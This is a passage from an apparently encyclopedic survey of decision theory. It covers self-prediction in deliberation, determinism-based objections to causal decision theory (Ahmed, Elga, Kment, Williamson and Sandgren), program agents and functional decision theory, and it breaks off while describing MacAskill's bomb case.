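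Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent may use a forecast of its own choice as a reason. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the thesis as a ban on taking such forecasts into account rather than on having them. Joyce thinks that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. Liu and Price say it is fallacious because, during deliberation, the forecast depends on the agent's reasons and so can't be one of them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) expresses doubt that letting such forecasts influence a decision is always a mistake, even if it leads the agent to mispredict itself or act against its preferences.

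Some cases support that doubt. Suppose you and a friend agreed to meet but forgot to say where. You usually go to the café, so your friend will probably expect you there and go there too, which gives you a good reason to go. Joyce could answer that your reason is where your friend will be, and that your habit is only evidence of it. But you still used a forecast of your own choice to work out where your friend will be. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds no argument that justifies a complete ban on using such forecasts in deliberation, although it holds that what an ideally rational and strong-willed person would do still has some authority over people who expect to fall short of it.

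### Does the agent have to believe that its options are open?

Peter van Inwagen thinks that people can deliberate about an act only if they believe it is possible for them to do it. In his example, we are in a room with two doors and know that one is locked, but not which one. We can deliberate about which handle to try, but not about which door to leave by. If he is right, someone who believes that determinism leaves only one possible act has contradictory beliefs whenever she deliberates.

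Tomis Kapitan and Derk Pereboom have defended weaker conditions, which a convinced determinist can meet. Kapitan argued in 1986 that a deliberator must assume that each act would follow if she chose it, and that nothing she believes settles which one she will choose. Pereboom similarly holds that the agent must not be certain what she will do, and that she must believe she would normally do whichever act she judges best as a result of deliberating. This second condition explains van Inwagen's example, because someone who judges it best to leave by the left-hand door can't assume that she will get out that way.

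If a program knows the code of planner() and today's map, "I will go right" contradicts what it knows, because the two together entail that the robot goes left. Pereboom allows for this by requiring only that the agent not *believe* that an option conflicts with what it takes as settled. The program can meet this condition only until it works out what its code implies.

If Jessica Taylor's theory works, her robot would be a counterexample to the view that an agent can't deliberate if it can predict its own choice. The robot knows what its code returns, and still compares its options by imagining that it had different code for each one. Pereboom could reply that the robot is only reviewing a choice it has already settled, as people do when they are certain they will refuse a bribe and go over their reasons for refusing.

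Hilary Bok, in *Freedom and Responsibility* (1998), gives a different reason why determinism doesn't make deliberation pointless. We use theoretical reasoning to work out what will happen and practical reasoning to decide what to do. An agent can't replace the second with the first, because what she will do depends on how she decides. If she stops weighing her options and waits to find out what she will choose, she stops the process whose outcome she was trying to predict.

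A short program shows the difficulty:

```
def waiter():
    return forecast(waiter)
```

If an agent calls forecast() on its own source code, and forecast() works by running that code, the run never ends, because each call starts another. If forecast() searches for proofs instead, the agent can predict its choice correctly without comparing its options. Suppose waiter() returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 2. By Löb's theorem, a long enough search will find that proof, so the program returns 1. It would do so even if the reward for returning 2 were a million times larger.

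A forecast from an outside source doesn't replace a decision either. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a case in which neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you have only evidence that you will. You would also learn something about your future by deciding to go, but on the basis of your reasons for going.

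### Agents built to predict themselves

In standard theories of reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, but it treats its own way of choosing as separate from the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, mostly at Google, define agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent. As the agent acts and observes, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and so also learns about itself.

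They chose this design mainly because other agents may be predicting the agent too. To predict them well, it has to consider what they expect it to do, which depends on what they think it expects, and so on. An agent's predictions become accurate as it learns if the true universe is among the hypotheses it considers. The hard part is finding a set of hypotheses broad enough to contain agents of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues do this with reflective oracles, the idealised black boxes that can answer questions about programs that consult them. Their most general agent is therefore a mathematical ideal that no one could run as a program.

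An agent chooses differently if it predicts its own behaviour along with that of others. If two AI systems come from the same base model, or have learned similar solutions to the same task, one system's choice is evidence about the other's. Only an agent that includes its own behaviour in its predictions can use that evidence, by reasoning that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. It evaluates an act by what the world would probably be like given that it does the act, as EDT recommends.

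Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies. Let *m* be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice, whatever that choice is. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2*m* and defecting is worth 3 - 2*m*. The agent should cooperate if *m* is above 75%, and for an exact copy *m* is 100%. A follower of CDT defects at any value of *m*, because its choice doesn't cause the other player's.

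Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need special assumptions to expect such similarities. Their ideal agent initially considers universes with shorter descriptions more likely, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that, under this starting belief, the agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its surroundings. They also prove that agents whose hypotheses include the truth settle into nearly optimal behaviour given their beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to others, even if some of those beliefs are wrong.

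These agents need probabilities for their own acts, which the strong thesis forbids. Something like the weak thesis still applies to them, because if they were certain they wouldn't do an act, they would again have to divide by zero.

Causal decision theorists can accept these agents' predictions and still reject how they choose. Two systems trained from the same base model behave alike because of their shared past, so cooperating because it is evidence that the other will cooperate resembles giving up harmless smoking in the lesion example. Meulemans and colleagues think the agent should cooperate anyway, because it is part of the world it is predicting and its actions are evidence about that world.

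## What should be held fixed if the past and the laws settle the choice?

Under CDT, an agent holds fixed whatever it can't affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what the agent will do. An agent that holds both fixed has only one act left to consider, so to evaluate any other act it must let the past or the laws vary, even though it can't affect either.

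In his blog post *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz states the general difficulty that two facts can each be outside your control even though something that follows from them is within it. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws together settle whether you raise your arm, and you control neither, but raising it still seems to be up to you. Defenders of the consequence argument would say that it isn't. Anyone who disagrees still has to say how an agent in such a world should compare its options.

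### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed presents the difficulty as a choice between two bets. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P, which is that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. He tells her what P is before she chooses.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
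| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. If Suzie thinks P has probability *p*, Bet 1 is worth 11*p* − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11*p* − 10. She can't affect what happened yesterday, so under CDT *p* is the same for both bets, and she should take Bet 1.

But Suzie believes determinism is true. If she takes Bet 1, the state of the world yesterday can't have caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, because it recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

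A causal decision theorist who has just lost her dollar can reply that Bet 2 would have cost her $10. This is true on Lewis's account, because a different choice would have required only a small miracle just beforehand, so P would still have been false. By the same reasoning, someone who took Bet 2 would have won $10 with Bet 1, even though nobody can win that $10 unless a law of nature fails.

Schwarz doubts that P is outside Suzie's control. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* (2021), he points out that P, the proposition that the past causes her to take Bet 2, can be true only if she takes Bet 2. She could therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, and if she controls P, CDT also recommends Bet 2.

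Ahmed gives a more precise version to prevent this. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 or lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers it. Schwarz objects that the word "actual" makes P ambiguous, as it does in "everything is just as it actually is". That sentence is trivially true, so betting against it seems foolish. But if you had done something else, not everything would have been as it actually is, so a causal decision theorist can seem committed to betting against a triviality. Schwarz also notes that if Billy settles the bet by watching Suzie's hand, the payoff depends on her hand, which she does control.

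In the version that Schwarz thinks avoids these problems, P is the proposition that one named system of laws, together with the state of the world 10,000 years ago, entails that you lower your hand. You badly want P to be true, but you also enjoy raising your hand. Schwarz doesn't have strong intuitions about this case, but he leans towards raising the hand, because P now looks like the forecast in Newcomb's problem. This version may therefore persuade only people who already favour one-boxing that CDT is wrong, even though the original bet looked like a refutation of it.

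### Outcomes that cannot happen

In Ahmed's table, Suzie can't take Bet 1 with P true or Bet 2 with P false. Bet 1 looks better in each column only because the table compares a possible outcome with an impossible one.

Toby Solomon argues that causal decision theorists face a general problem of this kind, even if the agent thinks only that its choice *might* be predetermined. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must then consider the state "the past and the laws make me take both boxes, and the million is there". One-boxing in that state is a contradiction, so it has no obvious value. But the usual reasoning for two-boxing gives each state the same probability whichever act the agent considers. The expected utility of one-boxing therefore includes a term with no value, which makes it undefined.

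Solomon describes three ways out, all of them costly:

1. The agent can assume while deliberating that nothing has predetermined its choice, even if its evidence suggests otherwise.
2. It can give the impossible combinations probability 0. The probability of a state then depends on the act, and an agent that is sure enough of predetermination may have to one-box.
3. It can give the impossible combinations a value anyway, such as $10 for taking Bet 1 when P is true. It will then take Bet 1.

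James Joyce comes close to the first option. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Joyce holds that if determinism is true in a bet like Ahmed's, only one act is compatible with the facts outside your control, so you aren't really facing a choice. Joyce concludes that you should evaluate your options as if determinism were false.

Kment objects with another pair of bets. A bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone almost certain of determinism should still bet on indeterminism.

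### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other case is harder for causal decision theorists to dismiss. In it, you have strong evidence for D, the claim that a certain deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature. You can endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should endorse D.

But suppose we hold the past fixed, as Lewis does. There are three possibilities:

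- D is true and you will endorse it. If you had denied it with the same past, your act would have broken D, so your denial would have been correct.
- D is true and you will deny it. If you had endorsed it, D would have been false, so your endorsement would have been wrong too.
- D is false. Denying it is then correct, and endorsing it is wrong.

Denying D is therefore at least as good as endorsing it in every case. Suppose you are 90% sure of D and think that, if it is true, it is equally likely to lead you to endorse it or to deny it. Then there is a 45% chance that D is true and leads you to endorse it, a 45% chance that D is true and leads you to deny it, and a 10% chance that D is false. Endorsing D has a 45% chance of being correct and denying it has a 55% chance, so you should deny D even though you are 90% sure of it.

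Schwarz imagines how you would explain this to a colleague. You would say that you believe the theory, but that because you are denying it, the theory would have been false if you had endorsed it, so you had no choice but to say something false.

One could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. The philosophers Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman defend accounts on which, if you had acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same but the past slightly different, perhaps in the arrangement of some atoms. This gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both of his cases. However, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson (not the one who discussed whales) and Sandgren (2021) describe a case in which the claim is about history instead of the laws. You are convinced of determinism, have excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular state, and must choose whether to endorse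 or deny that it was. If you endorse the claim, the account allows that the past would have been different if you had denied it, so your denial might also have been true. The earlier reasoning then lets you deny a well-supported claim about the past.

Schwarz goes further and supposes that you have strong evidence both for the laws and for a past that, under those laws, leads you to lower your arm. Lowering your arm signals that you accept both claims, while raising it signals that you think at least one is false. He thinks you should lower it. But if you raise it, the two claims can't both be true, so your signal is certain to be correct. For that reason, even EDT favours raising your arm, and it is not obvious that this is a mistake.

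### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that the trouble doesn't depend on a particular account of counterfactuals. He pairs the bet on the laws with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 if you keep your hand down. You can't affect what happened in 1900, and keeping your hand down pays $1,000 more whether or not H is true, so causal decision theorists favour keeping it down.

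Elga's proof covers any theory that, like CDT and EDT, evaluates an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it. He assumes that under this supposition the act has probability 1 and the probabilities of the possible cases add up to 1. The table gives each case a letter:

| Supposed act | D and H | D but not H | H but not D | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise hand** | *a* | 0 | *b* | *c* |
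| **Keep it down** | 0 | *e* | *d* | *f* |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true, H is true when you raise your hand, because the past must have been one that leads to your raising it, and false when you keep your hand down.

1. In the bet on the laws, endorsing D is correct with probability *a*, and denying it is correct with probability *d + f*. For endorsing to be better, *a* must be greater than *d + f*, and so greater than *d*.
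2. In the Newcomb case, H has probability *a + b* if you raise your hand and *d* if you keep it down. Keeping it down must be better however small the sure prize is compared with the million. This requires *a + b* to be no greater than *d*, so *a* can't be greater than *d*.
3. These two requirements contradict each other.

Suppose D stays 90% likely whether or not you raise your hand. H is then at least 90% likely if you raise it and at most 10% likely if you don't. Raising your hand is worth at least $900,000, and keeping it down at most $101,000. To an agent that stays confident in the laws, the past therefore looks like a good predictor, and the agent should one-box.

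Elga doesn't say which assumption to give up. One could hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when the payoff depends on the past. But he sees no obvious general rule for choosing which to hold fixed, especially when a decision combines both cases.

### Holding both fixed

Williamson and Sandgren want to hold both the past and the laws fixed. They offer two ways to do this.

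The first adds impossible worlds, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. If you endorse D, the nearest world in which you deny it has the same laws and past, even though they make denying it impossible. In that world, D is still true, so you are wrong to deny it. So you should endorse D whenever you think it more likely than not.

Williamson and Sandgren also need these worlds to contain as few impossibilities as they can. Otherwise the nearest world in which you deny D might be one in which you also endorse it, and so are still right about D. Schwarz proposed something similar in 2014 but worried about how to value an outcome that contains a contradiction. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value of such a world depends on what happens in it, such as whether you win or lose, although not everything that follows from the facts in that world has to be true there.

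Their other method uses only possible worlds and treats the bet as being about the *actual* laws. If you had denied D, you would have been in a world where D is false, but it would still have been true that the actual world, the one you are in now, obeys D, so your denial would have been wrong. A critic can insist that the bet is about D in the ordinary sense, so that its outcome depends on the laws of whichever world you end up in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this would not be a coherent decision, because your act would change what your options lead to.

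Both methods bring back the problem of Bet 1. If supposing a different act no longer changes P, Bet 1 again looks $9 better than Bet 2. Williamson and Sandgren also describe a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. If you are less than about 91% sure that you will take it, taking it has the higher expected value on the standard calculation, even though anyone who takes it loses $10.

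To avoid this, they ignore any outcome that the agent knows would break the actual laws and rescale the remaining probabilities. In Ahmed's first case, this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, leaving Bet 1 worth −$1 and Bet 2 worth $1, so Suzie should take Bet 2. In the bet on the laws, the agent usually doesn't know what D implies about their act, so no outcomes are removed.

Kment argues that this rule still fails in some cases. Let P be the proposition that the past and the actual laws make you keep your arm down, and suppose you are certain of determinism. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails, and you haven't seen the result. Raising your arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If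 you keep it down, P is true, so you have a 60% chance of winning. But each act can win or lose without breaking a law, so Kment argues that the rule removes no outcomes. It then recommends raising your arm because, for any fixed probability of P, the expected value of raising it is 40 cents higher.

In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) outlines another account on which both the laws and the initial conditions would have been the same had you chosen differently. He uses it to answer Ahmed's objections to CDT.

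### Supposing that the act is compatible with the past

Kment thinks causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causation matters. In his view, an agent should hold fixed all the facts that its decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. It should then evaluate each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with those facts.

In Ahmed's case, Suzie's taking Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if they lead her to take it, in which case P is false and she loses $1. Her taking Bet 2 is compatible with them only if P is true, so she wins $1. To compare the bets, she only has to consider different hypotheses about the facts her choice doesn't affect, without imagining a miracle or a contradiction.

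If you are certain that the unaffected facts settle your choice, Kment's rule gives the same answers as EDT. If you are certain that they don't, it gives the same answers as CDT. Otherwise, the value of each option is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values. Accepting the rule means accepting one-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable, and you think the million is 50% likely to be there. If you are certain that your choice isn't predetermined, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you are certain that it is, they are worth $990,000 and $11,000, as in EDT. With the same reliability and odds in both cases, a probability of about 0.2% that your choice is predetermined is enough for Kment's rule to favour one-boxing. Causal decision theorists who take determinism at all seriously would therefore have to give up two-boxing in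 this case.

Critics also object to a sudden jump in what you should do. On this view, you should two-box if you are certain that the past made your choice 99.99% likely but didn't settle it, and one-box if you are certain that the past settled it. Kment replies that the jump makes sense because, in the second case, learning that an option is compatible with the past tells you that you will take it, and therefore what the predictor probably forecast. This explains the jump only to someone who already accepts this way of evaluating options.

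His rule also gives a surprising answer in one bet on the laws. Let L be a deterministic theory. You know that one of three statements is true:

| Probability | L | What the past and laws settle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | true | you deny L |
| 10% | true | you assert L |
| 30% | false | neither; you have a 1 in 7 chance of asserting L |

You think L is 70% likely, but Kment recommends denying it. Asserting L is compatible only with the last two rows, where L has a 10 in 40 (1/4) chance of being true. Denying L is compatible with the first and last rows, where L has a 30 in 90 (1/3) chance of being false. Kment finds this recommendation plausible on reflection. But people who assert L in this situation are right 70% of the time, while those who deny it are right 30% of the time, which is a good reason to prefer EDT's answer.

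### Credences that change during deliberation

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but thinks it doesn't refute CDT. Elga assumes the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco argues that the agent may start with the same probabilities but change them while deliberating, because different prizes make different choices more likely. If the laws are a good predictor, an agent who becomes more confident that she will raise her hand also becomes more confident that the laws predict it.

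She illustrates this with a choice between staying in Hoboken and taking a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast you would go. You start 75% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so you lean towards staying, which makes staying look even better.

In a separate problem, another predictor put $20 in your bank account if she forecast that you would stay, and you can collect $5 in Secaucus if you go. Going is worth $5 more whatever she forecast, so a causal decision theorist goes. The agent starts both problems with the same probabilities but ends up with different ones, so it makes opposite choices.

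If you face both problems at once, the prizes add up, and neither act is better under both forecasts. Staying pays $30 if the predictors forecast staying and nothing if they forecast going, while going pays $25 or $20. CDT isn't committed to either choice in advance, so Fusco sees no conflict.

But changing the probabilities isn't enough to solve the problem with the bet on the laws. Suppose H has the same probability whichever act you consider, as it should if you can't affect the past. In Elga's table, *a + b* then equals *d*, so *a* is never greater than *d*. Endorsing D can therefore at best tie with denying it, whatever probabilities you have after deliberating. For endorsing D to be better than denying it, a causal decision theorist must also let the probability of H depend on the act or give some of the impossible cases a probability above zero.

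In 2021 Schwarz leaned towards saying that there is no fact about what you should do in either of Ahmed's cases, because the relevant way of supposing an act is undefined for them. This seems acceptable for the bet on the past, where people's intuitions differ, but it is hard to accept for the bet on the laws, since Schwarz himself finds it obvious that you should endorse a theory for which you have strong evidence.

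### When code and input replace the past and the laws

For a program, the code and input play the part of the past and the laws, so Ahmed's first bet needs only a few lines:

```
def payout():
    p = (agent() == 2)     # the proposition P
    choice = agent()       # the bet
    if choice == 1:
        return 10 if p else -1
    return 1 if p else -10
```

Both calls in payout() return the same value, as in Slepnev's world(), so returning 1 loses $1 and returning 2 wins $1. Slepnev's proof-search agent can prove this from the code, so it returns 2. An agent that holds p fixed and varies only the second call returns 1 and loses $1.

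Some of Schwarz's objections don't apply to this version. The first call settles P before the choice, so nobody has to watch the agent's hand, and P doesn't mention the actual world. But the question of control remains, because the second call can't change p, even though both calls return whatever the agent's code implies.

Even a causal decision theorist might return 2 if the agent can't tell which call it is in. On the first call, returning 2 instead of 1 makes P true and raises the payoff by $11, whatever the second call returns. On the second call, it lowers the payoff by $9. Returning 2 is therefore better if the agent thinks it is more than 45% likely to be in the first call. Neal makes the same point about people who might be the predictor's simulation.

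On a real computer, a hardware fault can serve as Lewis's small miracle. We can keep the code and input the same and imagine that the machine runs the code incorrectly. But this leads to the same trouble as the bet on the laws. Suppose a program has to report whether its computer is working, and it is 90% sure that it is. It doesn't yet know which report its code will produce, and considers "working" and "faulty" equally likely. If any report other than the one its code produces would require a fault, "faulty" has a 55% chance of being correct and "working" only 45%.

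Jessica Taylor's approach imagines different code for each option, which corresponds to letting the past vary. Holding the code, the input and the working hardware all fixed requires a logical counterfactual, which raises the same difficulties as Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds.

Kment's rule works for a program that doesn't yet know its output. The program can suppose that its code and input lead to 1, then suppose that they lead to 2, and find that returning 2 has the better outcome. But if it has already proved that it returns 2, it gives probability 0 to the claim that its code is compatible with returning 1, and the rule no longer assigns a value to returning 1. People don't know the past and the laws in enough detail to prove what they will choose, but a program that can read its own code might be able to.

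## Should we judge the single act or the code that produces it?

A deterministic agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can still deliberate about what to do. If there is a sensible answer, it might be about the act the agent performs now, given how the world already is, or about the code that produces the act, given everything else that depends on that code. Usually good code is just code that produces good acts. But the two judgments can differ when a predictor reads the code before the agent acts, or when another machine runs the same code.

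### Two copies of one program

Two computers that can't communicate run the same deterministic program on the same input. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Each program's only goal is a high payoff for itself.

Suppose the program follows CDT and gives probability *p* to the other program cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2*p*. Defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each.

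A program that reasons about the output the two machines share considers only the cases where they act alike. It gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the forecast in place of the other player's choice. Let *p* now be the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars. Two-boxing is worth 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing is better when 2,000,000*p* is more than 1,001,000, which gives the threshold of 50.05% mentioned earlier. For other prizes, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the sure prize to the larger one.

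The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the CDT calculation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes even if the accuracy is 100%.

### How functional decision theory evaluates an output

FDT turns the reasoning about shared output into a general procedure. The agent needs a model of the world with variables for the outputs of functions as well as for physical events. One variable stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure in its present situation. The agent can have this variable without knowing its value, just as someone can write "let *x* be the answer" before doing a sum. It then does the following:

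1. Set the variable to one of the possible outputs, ignoring whatever would normally determine it.
2. Recalculate everything that depends on the variable, including the agent's own act and any accurate prediction of it.
3. Leave everything else as it was, and work out the expected utility.
4. Repeat this for each possible output, and return the one with the highest expected utility.

CDT works almost the same way, except that the agent sets the variable for its physical act and recalculates only what that act causes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the wider relation "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems have this relation when they compute the same function, as the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe do. If someone copies down what one calculator shows, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are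 not connected, because the other would still be pink if one had been green.

A predictor's notes or mental model of the agent can count as depending on the agent's procedure even if imperfect, though errors weaken the connection. The lesion in the smoking example doesn't count, because it doesn't model anyone's decision. Finding these connections in general is still an open problem, so the agent has to receive them as part of its own model.

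Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it had a different decision procedure, and then copies the best one. The agent must still suppose that a function has an output it doesn't have, although the variant seems to avoid this. The predictor has studied the agent's actual procedure, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that procedure as if it behaved like the substitute.

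The agent doesn't have to be certain that the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a copy. Let *s* be the probability that the other player runs the agent's procedure, and suppose that otherwise its choice has no connection with the agent's. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player runs the procedure and 1 less if it doesn't, so an FDT agent cooperates if *s* is above 50%.

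EDT and FDT can recommend different acts even when the predictor is perfect. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because neither the act nor the procedure that produces it affects whether there are termites. Owners who would pay have termites as often as anyone else, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the letter comes.

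When a CDT or EDT agent observes something, it updates its probabilities and ignores the possibilities that the observation rules out. An FDT agent instead changes which variable it sets, from "my output" to "my output on seeing this". That output may have influenced whether the agent would see this, so the possibilities that were ruled out can still affect the calculation.

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows the effect. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but is 99% accurate at detecting lies. Dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents would see no benefit in paying once in the city, and the driver can usually tell this beforehand and leaves them behind. An FDT agent in the city compares two outputs for the situation "safely in the city". "Pay" leads to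 a rescue 99% of the time and an average loss of $10,990, while "don't pay" leads to a rescue 1% of the time and an average loss of $990,000. The agent therefore pays, although it is already safe. The same reasoning makes it leave the $1,000 behind in Drescher's game with transparent boxes.

### Does one copy control the other?

Some people who favour cooperating in the dilemma between copies say that each copy controls what the other does. Suppose the copies are light years apart, in identical rooms with identical whiteboards. Either copy can make any words it likes appear on the distant board, for any reason, by writing them on its own board. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it will fail, as long as both machines work properly and receive the same input.

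Suppose a program is copied on Monday, and the two copies choose in separate rooms on Friday. The program's code and its state on Monday settle what both copies will do. A compatibilist thinks the program can still be free to choose on Friday. If so, the argument goes, its choice also settles what Monday's state leads to, and therefore what the other copy does. This reverses the consequence argument by starting from the program's freedom and concluding that the program has a kind of control over what follows from the past. The control isn't causal, since no signal passes between the rooms, and it doesn't change anything that has already happened.

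According to the argument, a CDT agent also compares its options by payoffs that it shouldn't expect. If the agent is 99% sure that its copy will defect, it values cooperating at 0.02, even though it knows that a copy that cooperates always gets 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example with higher stakes, in which Death will meet a man in either Damascus or Aleppo. A CDT agent in the man's position treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so it acts as if it had at least a 50% chance of survival, although it knows it is certain to die. Someone then offers it a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so using it to choose a city would give the agent a real 50% chance of living. The agent turns it down because it calculates that the coin wouldn't improve its chances.

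It may be wrong to say that one copy of a program "controls" a distant copy. If it does, the distant copy controls it equally, and it seems more natural to say that their shared code determines both acts. But then the code is choosing, rather than the individual copy. A causal decision theorist can add that the acts match because the program was copied, and that many correlations with a common cause can't be exploited. And to an outsider who has read the code and knows that it defects, mutual cooperation is as impossible as one copy cooperating alone.

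The case for control is also weaker when the match is less exact. If one copy has a red hat and the other a blue one, their choices may still agree, but what they write on their whiteboards may not. Two similar people might make the same choice when real money is at stake but behave differently when they are playing around. Their choices would still be correlated, and an EDT agent would account for that, but neither person could make the other do whatever they wanted.

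Neal's causal reason for taking one box, that you might be the predictor's simulation, doesn't justify cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. A copy that cares only about its own payoff gains 1 by defecting, whichever copy it is. Even in Newcomb's problem, the reason works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. A selfish simulation that expects to be switched off after choosing gains nothing from the money.

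### When bad acts pay

Most causal decision theorists agree that one-boxers tend to get richer, but they reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally. An agent can have good reason to acquire that disposition, just as it would have good reason to believe that Paris is in Ohio if a rich person paid people to believe it. The payment wouldn't make the belief true, and by the same reasoning the prize doesn't make one-boxing the right act.

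Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could reward any decision theory, even one that always picks the first option alphabetically. But they think Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to what the agent will do, whatever its reasons. They also point out that a CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, since this would cause the predictor to put in the million. But it would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because that couldn't affect whether it had the lesion.

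The disagreement is sharper in their blackmail example. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim sends her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the people who would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it receives the letter and even if it knows that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes. It would pay if her error rate were above 0.1%.

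Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, calls this kind of advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version, paying $1 once would save the victim from ruin, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. People who refuse may be less likely to face blackmail, but this victim is already facing it and can't change that. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his view from premises both sides accept.

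Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, because it depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who have received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Among all agents the blackmailer might have targeted, those who would refuse lose less on average. This second comparison includes the code's effect on which situations the agent gets into. Schwarz thinks an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should care about that effect, but he doesn't think it settles what an agent holding the letter should do.

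Even the engineer has an alternative to FDT, which is to change what the agent wants. Suppose each program in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. If the other program cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3 + *p* and defecting 2 + *p*, so an ordinary CDT agent cooperates. Similarly, an agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

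He also describes a case where following FDT seems to make life worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, while a CDT agent in his position would remain childless and be happier. A defender could reply that if everyone in the family had followed CDT, the man wouldn't exist. Which theory does better again depends on whether we compare only people who already exist or include the effect of the code on who exists.

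### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects with a case that has no blackmailer and no one else who might learn from the agent's behaviour. You are the last person in the universe and face two open boxes. You can see that the left one contains a bomb, which will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases.

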